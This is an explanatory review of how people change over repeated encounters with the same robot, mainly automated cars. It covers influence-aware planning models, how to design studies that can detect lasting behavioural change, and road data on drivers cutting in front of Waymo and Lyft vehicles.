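# How people change when they meet the same robot repeatedly, and what the robot is responsible for

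## What changes between the first encounter and the thirtieth

People who meet the same robot many times, such as office workers who pass a delivery robot every morning or a household that lives with an assistive robot, notice what it does, form expectations about what it will do next time, and change how they act towards it. Meanwhile, the robot may be learning about them. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, point out that planning methods for robots often treat each of these meetings as an isolated event.

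The example used throughout is a commuter who drives the same stretch of motorway every morning. At the same junction each day, an automated car moves into her lane just ahead of her. It may be a different vehicle each time, but if the whole fleet runs the same software, she is in effect meeting one robot. On the first morning she brakes and lets it in. By the thirtieth she may brake without thinking about it, or she may accelerate as soon as its indicator comes on, closing the gap before the car can use it. Something about her has changed, and it could be any of several things.

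### Four kinds of change

Her braking on the first morning is an immediate reaction. It depends on where the two vehicles are at that moment and has no lasting effect on her, so the same merge the next day would produce the same braking. A robot can plan its actions to provoke such reactions. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) had a car account for its effect on the human driver when planning, and the resulting plans included merging in front of people to slow them down and backing up slightly at an intersection to get the other driver to go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres in as signals. This is usually called influence, meaning a change in human behaviour that is caused by the robot's actions and raises the robot's own score on its task.

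People can also develop a new strategy for a particular robot. After meeting the same self-driving car on several mornings, a commuter already plans to speed up if it indicates, even before it appears, though she may still brake for everyone else.

When people change their strategy, it is usually because their beliefs about the robot have changed. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports an example from an online game in which a person and an automated car met twenty times at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge. For 18 of the participants, the car was always cautious and backed off if they drove at it, even when it had the right of way. People usually took a few rounds to discover this. Sixteen of the 18 then took the car's right of way at least once, and they tended to keep doing so at every opportunity. One explained that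 "the other car was completely submissive". Their driving had changed because they now expected the car to back off. Only 32 per cent of the group called their own driving fair, while 91 per cent called the car's driving fair. Their idea of fair driving had therefore probably not changed, although Cooper and colleagues cannot show this because they asked only afterwards.

A person's beliefs about the robot also don't fully determine her strategy. The commuter may be quite certain that the car will always give way to her and still let it in, because she is in no hurry. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) treat such beliefs as part of a person's internal model of the robot, the surrounding world and her own preferences. This model changes with experience. They object that models that treat the encounter purely as a game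 capture how a person reacts but not whether she has learned anything.

Last, the commuter's preferences or general habits may change. She might come to enjoy the contest for the gap, or start closing gaps on human drivers too. Preferences are harder to identify than beliefs, and the models sometimes don't clearly separate the two. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) describes one model in which a person's reward function can change to match the robot's as they see the robot's actions and the results. In the paper's example, a person learns the true best response to a robot action, which seems at least as much a corrected belief as a new preference.

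How long a change lasts is a separate question from what has changed. Van Zoelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors*, define co-adaptation as a process in which at least two parties change their behaviour or mental models at the same time while working together. It generally takes seconds or minutes, and they note that the results need not persist in other settings or at later times. A habit shift is a change in how a person acts that lasts into later encounters. It is carry-over if it also appears with other people or machines, or after the robot has gone. The commuter who blocks only the automated car shows a habit shift. If she starts blocking her neighbours as well, that is carry-over, and it becomes reasonable to ask whether the robot has had a side effect, meaning a change it causes that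 is not part of its task.

A commuter may block the car because she thinks it will always brake, or because doing so has become a habit. The car may be unable to distinguish these cases, since it detects only a vehicle accelerating into the gap, but they call for different remedies. Changing the software so that the car no longer always brakes should stop her in the first case, but may not in the second.

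### A small model of the merge

The models robots use to handle all this share a few terms. In an invented example, the car gets 10 points on a morning when it merges and the commuter lets it in, loses 6 when she closes the gap and it has to brake hard, and gets 2 when it waits and slots in behind her. These points are the reward, a score for how well things went, which the car tries to maximize. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation, for example "merge if the gap is longer than two cars, otherwise wait".

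A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the robot, the reward for each action in each state, and the probability that an action taken in one state leads to each possible next state. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state, not on how it came about. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-robot cross-training*, wrote such an MDP for an industrial robot with a human co-worker. After the robot acts, the next state is uncertain only because it depends on what the person then chooses to do.

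In the motorway case, let p be the probability that the commuter yields. Merging is then worth 10p − 6(1 − p) = 16p − 6 points on average, which is more than the 2 points for waiting whenever p is above one half.

The difficulty is that the car cannot look p up. Suppose it allows for two sorts of commuter, an easy-going one who yields nine times in ten and a stubborn one who yields two times in ten, and starts at even odds between them. Then she blocks a merge. A stubborn commuter does that with probability 0.8 and an easy-going one with probability 0.1, so the odds are now eight to one that she is stubborn. The robot's belief is this spread of probability over whatever it cannot see. (The commuter has beliefs about the car as well, and the two are easy to confuse.)

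A mixed-observability Markov decision process, or MOMDP, is an MDP in which the robot sees part of the state and has to infer the rest. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, use one for a case very like the commuter's. The positions and speeds of the two vehicles are visible. Two things about the person are not:

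- The latent strategy, written z, is her current way of acting, such as driving defensively or aggressively.
- The long-term human state, written φ, is the slowly changing part of her that governs how z changes. It might be a set of rules, such as "slow down if the car merges, accelerate otherwise".

A person's actions around the robot car depend on the traffic and on her mood, z. Her mood changes according to a pattern, φ, and φ itself changes as she repeatedly experiences the car's behavior. A static human model holds φ fixed, so her mood can still change from one morning to the next, but always according to the same pattern. A dynamic human model lets φ change with her experience of the robot.

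Mun and colleagues use the same two layers but define them more narrowly. Their φ is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how the driver sees the robot, from assertive to defensive, and their z is the weight she puts on getting ahead as against avoiding a collision. A driver who thinks the robot is defensive tends to put more weight on getting ahead. Because φ affects her driving only through z, the car has to infer her opinion from weak evidence, such as a burst of acceleration. That is one reason why a good MOMDP policy will sometimes use a morning's encounter mainly to learn what kind of driver the car is dealing with.

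Two terms from game theory recur in this literature, and Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) explain both in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*. In a Nash outcome, neither side can gain by changing its own action alone. In a Stackelberg outcome, one side commits to an action first and the other gives its best response. A car that moves into the lane and relies on the commuter to brake is the Stackelberg leader. Once she has learned that the car always yields, she can become the leader by accelerating first.

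### Who adapts to whom

Nikolaidis and colleagues distinguish three kinds of adaptation by what the robot assumes about the person. In robot adaptation, the robot takes the person's reward as its own and has to learn what it is. On the motorway, a car would learn how large a gap the commuter likes and leave it for her. In human adaptation, the robot keeps its own reward and starts with a model of how people respond to it, and only the person changes. This happens when the commuter gradually learns how a car with fixed software behaves. In mutual adaptation, the robot and the person adjust to each other. The robot does not know at first how readily this person will change, so it estimates that from what she does and acts on the estimate.

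Cross-training is the best-known early case of a robot that learns what a person prefers. Nikolaidis and Shah borrowed the idea from human teams, whose members sometimes swap jobs to find out what their colleagues need from them. In their study, a person and a simulated robot had to place screws in three positions and drill them. In the forward phase, the person placed the screws and the robot drilled, while the program counted what the person did in each situation and updated its transition probabilities. Then they swapped roles, and the program added a fixed bonus to the reward for every drilling action the person chose. After each round of both phases, the program computed a new policy from the updated probabilities and rewards.

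Some of the 36 participants cross-trained, and the others kept to placing screws and marked each robot action as good, neutral or bad. Afterwards the robot's policy matched 96 per cent of the drilling actions that the cross-trained people wanted, against 75 per cent in the other group. The participants then worked with a real robot arm. Among the 20 people who favoured the same way of doing the job, the cross-trained ones waited for the robot for an average of 7.19 seconds and the others for 10.17, a difference of 29 per cent. Nikolaidis and Shah call this a 41 per cent decrease, but 41 per cent is how much longer the other group waited.

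It is debatable whether cross-training is one-way. Nikolaidis and Shah present it as mutual because swapping roles gives the person a chance to adapt too, and 8 of the 36 people changed their preferred way of working during the training. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) classes it as one-way because the algorithm contains no model of human adaptation. The later classification is more useful to a designer. The cross-trained robot keeps a running count of what the person has done, so when she changes her mind, it averages the new behaviour in with the old. The program doesn't represent the change or the possibility that the robot caused it.

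That has two drawbacks. *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2014) compared cross-training with a MOMDP in which the hidden quantity was the type of person the robot was working with. The two did about equally well while users stuck to the actions they had demonstrated. As users departed further from them, the cross-trained policy earned less reward, while the MOMDP policy continued to perform well. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa also object that a person's preferred way of doing a job may be a poor one. When a person and a robot carry a table through a door, for example, the orientation the person prefers may leave the robot's sensor facing away from the opening.

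Robots have since become better at adapting to a person whose goals change, but the two don't necessarily influence each other. In *I've Changed My Mind* (2025), a robot helps a simulated partner prepare a meal and has to notice from the partner's actions when the partner switches recipes. The study says earlier work commonly assumed that the partner had one fixed goal. Its own simulated partner switches at random, so the robot is tracking a change it did not cause, whereas the commuter changes plans in response to the car.

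Researchers in this area use terms loosely, so readers need to check what each study means by them. In *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) found researchers using "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably, and using "co-" to mean sometimes "collaborative" and sometimes "mutual". They classed about 84 per cent of the studies in their review as two-way, but that figure can't be generalised to the whole field because the review set out to exclude work in which only the machine adapts.

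### The plan and the person it produces

A designer who tests the car on its first day is testing it on a commuter who has never met it. The invented numbers show how badly that can mislead. Say she begins by yielding with probability 0.9. Each merge lowers that by 0.05, and each morning on which the car waits raises it by 0.05, up to the original 0.9. Over thirty mornings, four simple policies collect the following points on average:

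| Policy | Points over thirty mornings |
|---|---|
| Merge every morning | −43 |
| Wait every morning | 60 |
| Merge only when the chance of yielding that day is above one half | 98 |
| Merge and wait on alternate mornings | 156 |

A car with a static model, which treats the 0.9 as permanent, would merge every morning and predict a score of 252 points. Under the third policy, the car has an exact estimate of the commuter's state of mind every day, but it still scores 58 points less than a car that simply alternates, because it doesn't account for how merging today affects the commuter tomorrow. A robot's model therefore needs to include how the robot's actions change a person, as well as track her current state accurately.

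Real drivers change quickly in simulators. Sagheb and colleagues had 10 people drive alongside a car that planned with a static model and tried to slow them down, twelve times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. In all three settings, they got significantly further along the road in the last encounter than in the first. Growing skill at the controls probably doesn't explain this, because all of them had practised without the car until they scored at expert level. Another 45 people, who chose online between yielding and passing, also passed more often by the end, except at the roundabout, where hardly anyone had yielded to begin with. These participants earned points for getting ahead and lost only points if they crashed, so people might take longer to start testing the car on a real motorway.

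Mun and colleagues saw the same drift with a car that made it clear that it was giving way. Thirty people encountered it in twenty consecutive merges, and they took more of the road from it as the series went on.

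## Designing a study that can show people have changed

When drivers take more of the road from an automated car on the twentieth merge than on the first, they may have learned that the car gives way. They may also have got better at the simulator, grown impatient, or worked out how to score points. Researchers can separate these explanations only if they plan for them before the first encounter. For the motorway merge, a full plan might look like this:

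| Step | In the commuter's case | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Record behaviour without the robot | Human drivers merge ahead of her | She always drove this way |
| Train until skill stops improving | She drives in traffic until her scores level off | Practice |
| Repeat the encounters | The automated car merges thirty times over several weeks | Novelty |
| Run a comparison group | Other drivers meet a human, or a different robot, equally often | Effects of repetition itself |
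| Remove the robot | The automated car stops appearing | A reaction that ends when the robot leaves |
| Test with another partner | A stranger merges ahead of her | A change confined to one partner |

None of the driving experiments below takes all six steps, though a study of autistic children comes close.

### Before the robot appears

Without a recording from before the robot arrived, researchers can't tell a driver who has always blocked people from one who learned to do it from the robot. The merging cars in that recording should have human drivers, because people may treat an automated car differently from the start. *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* (Ma and Zhang, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 36 drivers encountered both human-driven and automated vehicles. Those with an aggressive or moderate driving style were more likely to behave aggressively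 towards the automated vehicle. If such a driver blocks the robot on day thirty, she may have been willing to do so on day one. Researchers therefore need to record both how she treats human drivers and how she treats the robot the first time they meet.

Practice is a problem because someone new to a simulator steers badly, and as she improves she will get further along the road whatever the robot does. Training her until her scores level off removes most of this effect, but not all of it if she trains on an empty road, because getting past another car also takes practice.

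### Novelty, order and the people who leave

People often behave differently once a robot stops being new. *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019) defines long-term interaction as interaction that continues after the novelty has faded. Researchers can't know in advance when this will happen, so they have to measure the same behaviour several times and see when it settles.

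*Living with Robots* (Koay, Syrdal and colleagues, 2007) measured how close people let a robot drive up to them in a house at the University of Hertfordshire. Participants pressed a button when the robot had come close enough. They did this in weeks one and two, and again in week five, after sessions in which they played a game with the robot or had it around while they watched television. The average distance was 565 millimetres in the first week, 570 in the second and 514 in the fifth, so a study that ended after two weeks would have missed the drop. However, the drop rests on only 12 people and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The study also had no comparison group that visited the house equally often without meeting the robot, so the drop may reflect people getting used to the house and the experimenters.

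*How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), which followed blind people using a navigation robot in three sessions over three weeks, also warns that early behaviour often differs substantially from stable use. The gaps between sessions matter too, because thirty merges in an hour would show how fast the commuter learns in one sitting, but not whether she would still block the car the next morning.

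The order of the settings can also make it look as if people have changed. If every driver met the car first on a highway and last at a roundabout, a difference between the two kinds of road would look like an effect of experience. Giving people the settings in different orders prevents this.

Dropout is harder to fix. Suppose ten drivers start a study, five who yield to the robot and five who block it, and three of the blockers quit out of irritation. The share who yield rises from 50 to 71 per cent, although nobody has changed. The remedy is to compare each person with her own earlier behaviour, and to check how those who left had behaved. Koay and colleagues started with 33 people and continued with 12, partly for lack of resources. In week one the full group had stopped the robot about 568 millimetres away on average, and the 12 had stopped it at 565, so the people who stayed were not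 unusually comfortable with it at the start.

A study's total number of participants can hide changes within its groups. In *I Can See it in Your Eyes* (2021), three groups met a robot with a humanlike, mechanical or mixed appearance in three sessions about a week apart, while the researchers tracked their gaze. Five people who already knew the robot had been excluded. The number of people with usable gaze data fell only from 47 to 41 overall, but it fell from 16 to 11 in the mechanical group and rose from 14 to 17 in the humanlike one, so the averages for the first and last sessions come from partly different people. The problem is worse in public places because, as *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) points out, most studies there look at isolated encounters or pool different users.

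### Choosing a comparison group

People change with repetition whether they are dealing with a robot or a person. Suppose that over thirty mornings the share of drivers who yield to the automated car falls from 80 to 50 per cent. In a second group, who meet the same human driver at the junction every morning, it falls from 90 to 70 per cent. The extra fall from meeting the robot is 30 − 20 = 10 percentage points. Comparing the two groups only on the last morning would give 20 points, because people already yielded less to the automated car at the start. Statisticians call the first calculation difference-in-differences. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if they had met the same partner.

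People in the comparison group must keep the same partner throughout. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026), 96 people played 3,456 encounters in which one person controlled a pedestrian and another a vehicle, under a pairing scheme meant to limit learning. That gives a good record of how people treat each other without much shared history, but it would be the wrong comparison for a robot that a commuter has met thirty times.

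Comparing the robot with a human partner shows whether the change is peculiar to robots. Designers more often want to know whether different software would have affected people differently, so the second group should meet another robot instead. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) used data from 50 drivers who met three automated cars in a simulator. One car always yielded, one never did, and one imitated human drivers. The drivers responded differently to the three cars, but the analysis did not cover change over time.

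Their method would suit a longer study. It predicts the driver's acceleration u with a response map:

u = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + b

x₁ and x₂ are the recent positions of her car and the automated one, over a three-second window that ends half a second before she acts. The weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b are estimated from the data. Researchers could fit the formula once to her early encounters and once to her late ones. A clear difference in the weights would suggest that the rule she follows in responding had changed. Counting how often she yields is less informative, since she may yield less because the automated car arrives later.

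People may also be responding to the word "machine" rather than to what the machine does. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* describes an experiment that can separate the two. Participants played a cooperation game with other people or with software agents that were fair, always cooperative or selfish. In one version they knew what their partner was, and in another they did not. When they knew, they cooperated with the fair agents about as much as with humans, but less with the selfish and the always cooperative agents. The choice of participants also matters. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States and found that only the Americans cooperated less with an AI than with a human.

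### After the robot has gone

In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) took a machine away halfway through an experiment. Pairs of online participants steered small robotic cars towards each other on a single road for ten rounds, and earned more the sooner they arrived. When they steered manually and could not send messages, one gave way to the other in 34.6 per cent of rounds. With autosteering, which made both cars swerve at the last moment, the figure was 4.7 per cent, because most people drove straight on.

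In a further experiment, 15 pairs had autosteering for five rounds and then drove manually for five. They did not give way significantly more often than Shirado and colleagues would have expected had autosteering stayed on (p = 0.826). Another 15 pairs switched from manual driving to autosteering and changed their driving quickly, so the experiment was large enough to detect a big effect.

The self-centred driving therefore continued for at least five rounds without the machine. But each driver still had the same partner, and may have kept going straight because she expected that partner to do the same. Pairing each driver with a stranger in round six would have shown whether she drove this way with other people too or only with that partner.

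Law and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the effectiveness of robot-based to human-based intervention in improving joint attention*, tested people with another partner. They studied joint attention in 38 autistic children. Joint attention means following another person's gaze or pointing, or directing that person's attention to something. Half the children watched two robots perform short plays, and the other half watched human actors perform the same plays, in six sessions over three weeks. A human examiner tested all the children beforehand, immediately afterwards and a month later, with different toys in each of the later tests.

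A month after the last session, the children who had watched robots were responding to joint attention and initiating it more than before the training. The other group showed no significant change. This is good evidence that what children learned from robots carried over to interaction with a person. It is weaker evidence that robots teach better than people, because the robot sessions followed the prescribed procedure 97 per cent of the time and the human sessions only 80 per cent.

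The simulator project *Behavioral Reactions and Adaptations of Manual Drivers in Mixed Traffic* is meant to run a similar test for driving, showing whether people who share a highway with law-abiding automated cars also drive more lawfully when none is nearby. The German research foundation DFG lists it as running since 2023.

### Thirty-six encounters with the same car

The driving study by Sagheb and colleagues, in which people gave way less to an automated car the more often they met it, takes some of these steps but not others. The car's score rose as the participant slowed down and fell by 10 points if they collided. In the car's model of the participant, she wanted to go fast but would lose 100 points for a collision, so the model predicted that moving into her path would reliably slow her. Because this model was static, the car planned each of the 36 encounters as a new game.

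The 10 in-person drivers used a steering wheel and pedals, while the 45 online participants watched an animation of the start of each encounter and picked their response from a menu. The order of the highway, intersection and roundabout encounters varied from person to person.

Online, people passed the car significantly more often in the final encounter than in the first (Z = −5.798, p < 0.001). Because each choice was a simple yield or pass, the Z values also reveal how many people switched. If *a* people went from yielding to passing and *b* went the other way, the size of Z is (*a* − *b*)/√(*a* + *b*). Working backwards gives these counts:

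| Setting | Reported Z | Switched to passing | Switched to yielding | Same choice both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | −4.583 | 21 | 0 | 24 |
| Intersection | −3.838 | 20 | 2 | 23 |
| Roundabout | −1.155 | 8 | 4 | 33 |

About half the participants made the same choice at the beginning and end, even on the highway. Online, the change at the roundabout was not significant (p = 0.248), but few participants had yielded there to begin with, so the measure had too little room to change. Among the in-person drivers, for whom the researchers measured distance travelled, the roundabout produced the clearest change. The online result is therefore poor evidence that people don't adapt at roundabouts.

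For the in-person drivers, the combined test of distance travelled gave t(29) = −5.952, p < 0.001. The 29 is the number of cases minus one, so the test used 30 cases, but these came from only 10 people, each driving in three settings. A bold driver is probably bold in all three, so counting her three times makes the result look more certain than it is. The combined online test has the same fault, since it treats 45 people as 135 cases.

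Each driver counts only once in the separate tests for each setting. These tests gave t(9) = −2.4 on the highway, −3.1 at the intersection and −5.6 at the roundabout, all significant at the 0.05 level. The highway result, with a p-value of roughly 0.04, would not pass a strict correction for running three tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.017. People did drive differently by the end, but the evidence is weaker than the combined figure suggests. It would have been better to average each driver's three changes and test the ten averages.

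Training the in-person drivers to expert level was a sensible precaution. The online results also suggest that better steering doesn't explain the change, because people choosing from a menu had no steering to improve. But the training included no automated cars, so participants could still have been learning how to get past a car that cuts in, whoever was driving it. They could also have been learning which choices scored points. A second group facing a human driver, or a car with different software, would have helped to settle this.

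The study also didn't test people after the car left. Sagheb and colleagues suggest that cars which repeatedly merge in front of people may make them more aggressive drivers. This is plausible, but nobody in the experiment drove among other people afterwards. The existing data might still show whether the change spread from one of the three settings to another. Each person could start in only one setting, so most of the "first" encounters in the analysis came after that person had already met the car in another.

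*Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) reported the same experiment earlier, with the hypothesis that the car's influence would decrease and people would yield less. The results support that. The hypothesis in the 2025 version is instead that existing approaches "will fail to regulate how they influence the human driver", which is vaguer and harder to refute. The experiment does establish that a car with a static human model had less influence on these people by the end than at the start, which is reason enough to look for a better controller, as Sagheb and colleagues went on to do. It does not establish that people learned something specific to this car, or that the change lasted.

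### Two cars on the same bridge

The earlier one-lane bridge experiment by Cooper and colleagues does have a comparison group. Besides the 18 people whose car always backed off, 37 others met a car that retaliated. If they took its right of way, it honked, and in the next round it blocked the bridge long enough to leave them at most 2 cents of a 13-cent payment. If they then behaved, it returned to cooperating.

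Among people who took the car's right of way at least once, 14 of 31 in the retaliation group never did it again, compared with none of 16 in the other group (p = 0.0016). Excluding people who never took it is fair because the two cars behaved identically until the first offence. Both groups had the same bridge, pay and number of rounds, so practice or boredom can't easily explain the difference, and something about the car's behaviour caused it.

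It is less clear what caused the change, because the horn and the punishment came together. Cooper and colleagues had noticed that without the horn, people did not understand why the car behaved as it did. Answers to their survey suggest that the lost money mattered most, but a group that heard only the horn would test this better.

In this experiment, the cautious car was not designed to influence anyone, and the retaliating car became more effective once people had experienced the punishment. Sagheb and colleagues therefore describe the experiment poorly when they cite it as evidence that robots quickly lose their ability to influence people.

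Cooper and colleagues did not test people after the retaliating car had gone. They could have replaced it with the cautious one for a few more rounds. Drivers who went back to taking the right of way would have shown that they had been avoiding a penalty, while those who kept waiting their turn might have formed a habit. The researchers would have had to tell drivers about the replacement, as Shirado and colleagues did when they switched off the autosteering, because a driver who never tests the new car can't discover that it is harmless.

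## What has been observed on roads, in homes and in public places

Researchers can replace one robot with another partway through a laboratory study, but on public roads they mostly have to work with recordings that automated cars make of the traffic around them, each only seconds long. From these, researchers can learn whether people treat automated cars differently from human drivers, but not whether a particular driver has changed, because the recordings don't identify drivers or count their earlier encounters with automated cars.

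Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, found that most research on how drivers interact with automated cars uses simulators, presumably because tests with real cars are risky. The simulated car usually follows a fixed script, so it can't adapt to the driver. When it does react, participants rarely meet it more than a few times. In one of the most comprehensive studies they reviewed, 24 participants met the car three times each.

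### Gaps around automated cars

Drivers often seem to follow automated cars more closely than they follow each other. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) lists several studies that found shorter headways (the time between one vehicle and the next). These include a field experiment with an automated Chevrolet Bolt at Texas A&M University, and analyses of recordings from Lyft's test cars and from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company.

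How closely people follow an automated car may depend more on what they believe about it than on how it drives. In *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior* (2020), Zhao and colleagues had 10 drivers make 14 runs each, at up to 60 kilometres per hour, following an automated car and a human-driven one. The drivers could recognise the automated car as automated in only some of the runs. According to Rahmani and colleagues' summary, only the drivers who believed in the technology followed the automated car more closely. With 10 drivers in total, the groups of believers and sceptics were very small.

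Jiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond behavioural change*, doubt that the shorter headways in the recordings reflect a change in behaviour. The drivers who follow automated cars may be a biased sample. Automated cars also move differently from human-driven cars, and a driver who always follows by the same rule will keep a different average gap if the car ahead accelerates more gently.

An average can shift without anyone changing how they drive. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, put 63 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator for up to four drives of about eight minutes each. Automated trucks made up between 20 and 80 per cent of the other traffic. Drivers spent 28.5 per cent of their following time less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead at the lowest share of automated trucks,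 and 18.1 per cent at the highest.

The drivers appeared more careful because they were following trucks more often, for 48 per cent of the time instead of 8, and people leave longer gaps behind trucks. Their gaps behind each type of vehicle stayed the same. A calculation from these figures shows that a driver who always spent 31 per cent of her time close behind when following a car, and 5 per cent when following a truck, would produce both the earlier and the later average. Anyone who judges a robot fleet by average gaps could mistake this for a change in drivers' habits.

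Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, studied a situation closer to the commuter's merge, except that the human driver moved in. They searched 25,906 nine-second recordings from Waymo cars and found 706 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car and 3,172 ahead of human-driven vehicles nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres in front of the human-driven vehicles.

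They suggest that drivers may be exploiting a car that they expect to give way, or may have learned that its reliable braking makes a short gap less risky. Both are plausible, but the short gaps could also be due to differences in speed, since a driver who is pulling away needs less room. Drivers cutting in ahead of a Waymo car were typically going 6.9 kilometres per hour faster than it was, compared with 3.8 when they cut in ahead of a human driver. In 91 per cent of the Waymo cases, the gap was not closing when the driver crossed into the lane.

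Alhuraish and colleagues repeated the comparison for vehicles travelling at similar speeds and still found a difference, 7.51 metres against 9.25, but they matched the speed of the vehicle behind, not the difference in speed between the two. They acknowledge that Waymo cars leave more space ahead, which may make shorter cut-ins possible. Gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo car, at 9.1 per cent against 14.4, which is evidence against widespread bullying.

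### Junctions without signals

At a junction where every approach has a stop sign, drivers have to work out who goes first. Rahmani and colleagues found about 2,600 encounters at such junctions in 20-second recordings from self-driving Waymo cars in six cities and Lyft cars in Palo Alto. The Lyft cars drove more cautiously than the Waymo cars. When a human driver went first, the Lyft cars reached the point where the two paths crossed an average of 7.4 seconds after the human had left it. When both drivers were human, the average gap in the same recordings was 4.7 seconds. In the Waymo data, the average gap was 5.3 seconds when a Waymo car followed a human and 4.1 seconds when both drivers were human.

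To see whether people took advantage of this, Rahmani and colleagues calculated how hard the second vehicle would have had to brake to avoid a collision:

required deceleration = v² / 2d

Here v is the vehicle's speed and d its distance from the point where the two paths meet. They took the highest value in each encounter. These are the averages for crossing paths, in metres per second squared:

| Who went second | Waymo recordings | Lyft recordings |
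|---|---|---|
| Automated car, after a human | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Human, after another human | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Human, after an automated car | 0.69 | 0.88 |

The middle row shows that Lyft cars needed to brake about as hard as people do for each other, with no significant difference between the averages, and that Waymo cars needed to brake less. This weakens Rahmani and colleagues' conclusion that human drivers bully Lyft cars more than Waymo cars.

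As a second piece of evidence, they worked out which vehicle would arrive first at each moment of the approach if both kept their speed. Human drivers who went ahead of a Lyft car had more often been on course to arrive second, which would fit with them accelerating to get in front. But a cautious car that slows down early would create the same pattern even if the human driver did nothing unusual.

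The bottom row of the table shows a different problem. People had to brake harder after an automated car than after another human. Rahmani and colleagues suggest this may be because people couldn't tell whether the automated car was going to move. They also warn that drivers who meet cars from several manufacturers may form inconsistent expectations. The commuter might learn that automated cars wait, then expect the same of one that doesn't.

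### What pedestrians say and what they do

Some of the evidence on pedestrians comes from asking them what they would do. Ye, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Wait or cross?*, showed 603 people virtual-reality videos of automated trucks travelling in a platoon, a group that drives close together under automatic control. Participants watched an average of about five gaps before choosing to cross, and the gap they accepted averaged 5.35 seconds. Those who trusted automated trucks more saw less risk in crossing, and perceived risk had the strongest influence on participants' choices. If polite robots build trust, pedestrians might become bolder over time, but a one-time survey can't show whether they do.

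People also behave differently in virtual reality. *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (2024) compared how people crossed in front of an automated vehicle at a real crosswalk and a simulated one. Participants were clearly more cautious in the simulation in two of the four tasks, and the result was uncertain in the other two. In questionnaires, they reported feeling safer when the vehicle used a display to signal that it would yield, but at the real crosswalk the display did not make them decide to cross any sooner if the vehicle was braking hard.

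Pedestrians who regularly meet robotaxis may not come to expect the cars to always stop. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes how the journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars driving past as he tried to cross a street in San Francisco. A pedestrian with that experience might well learn to wait for the cars to pass.

### When the robotaxis became more assertive

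Waymo's expansion has made repeated encounters with its cars common. By August 2026 they were in 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). The company also changed how the cars drive, to a style it called "confidently assertive". In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Bindley recalled that early Waymo cars always let the other driver go if both reached a four-way stop together. By December 2025, a Waymo car that arrived first was more likely to take its turn.

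The change was gradual. Waymo (2022) had already said its cars drove more confidently after software updates the previous year, for example when squeezing between a double-parked truck and an oncoming car.

This could be mutual adaptation, with people learning to push in and the company responding. Some people do report pushing in. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* quotes a driver who goes first at stop signs, even when it isn't her turn, because she knows that a Waymo car will wait. By her own account, she has developed a strategy specific to one robot, as the commuter has.

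The company gave other reasons for the change, however. A senior product director told Bindley that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that assertiveness was necessary to expand in San Francisco (*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, The Wall Street Journal, 2025). Passengers may have wanted the change too, since *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) lists over-cautious driving among robotaxi users' main frustrations. None of this shows that Waymo was reacting to drivers who had learned to exploit its cars.

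The Wall Street Journal also describes a pedestrian who changed his mind about Waymo's cars after a single encounter. One began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it on a crosswalk, and he concluded that the company had made the programming more aggressive. Others still report cautious driving, such as a reader in Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) who describes cars that freeze at minor obstacles and cause traffic jams. As far as these reports show, Waymo has not published how often drivers cut in front of its cars or took their turn before and after the change.

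Another Waymo product director, David Margines, argued in comments reported by SFist (2025) that an assertive car is more predictable because it behaves as people expect a human driver to. That may be true for someone meeting one for the first time, but a car that always lets her go first is already very predictable to someone who meets it regularly. After the update, her well-founded expectation was wrong, and she could find this out only by pulling out in front of a car that no longer waited. An operator that makes its robots more assertive therefore has to allow for the habits people formed around the old software.

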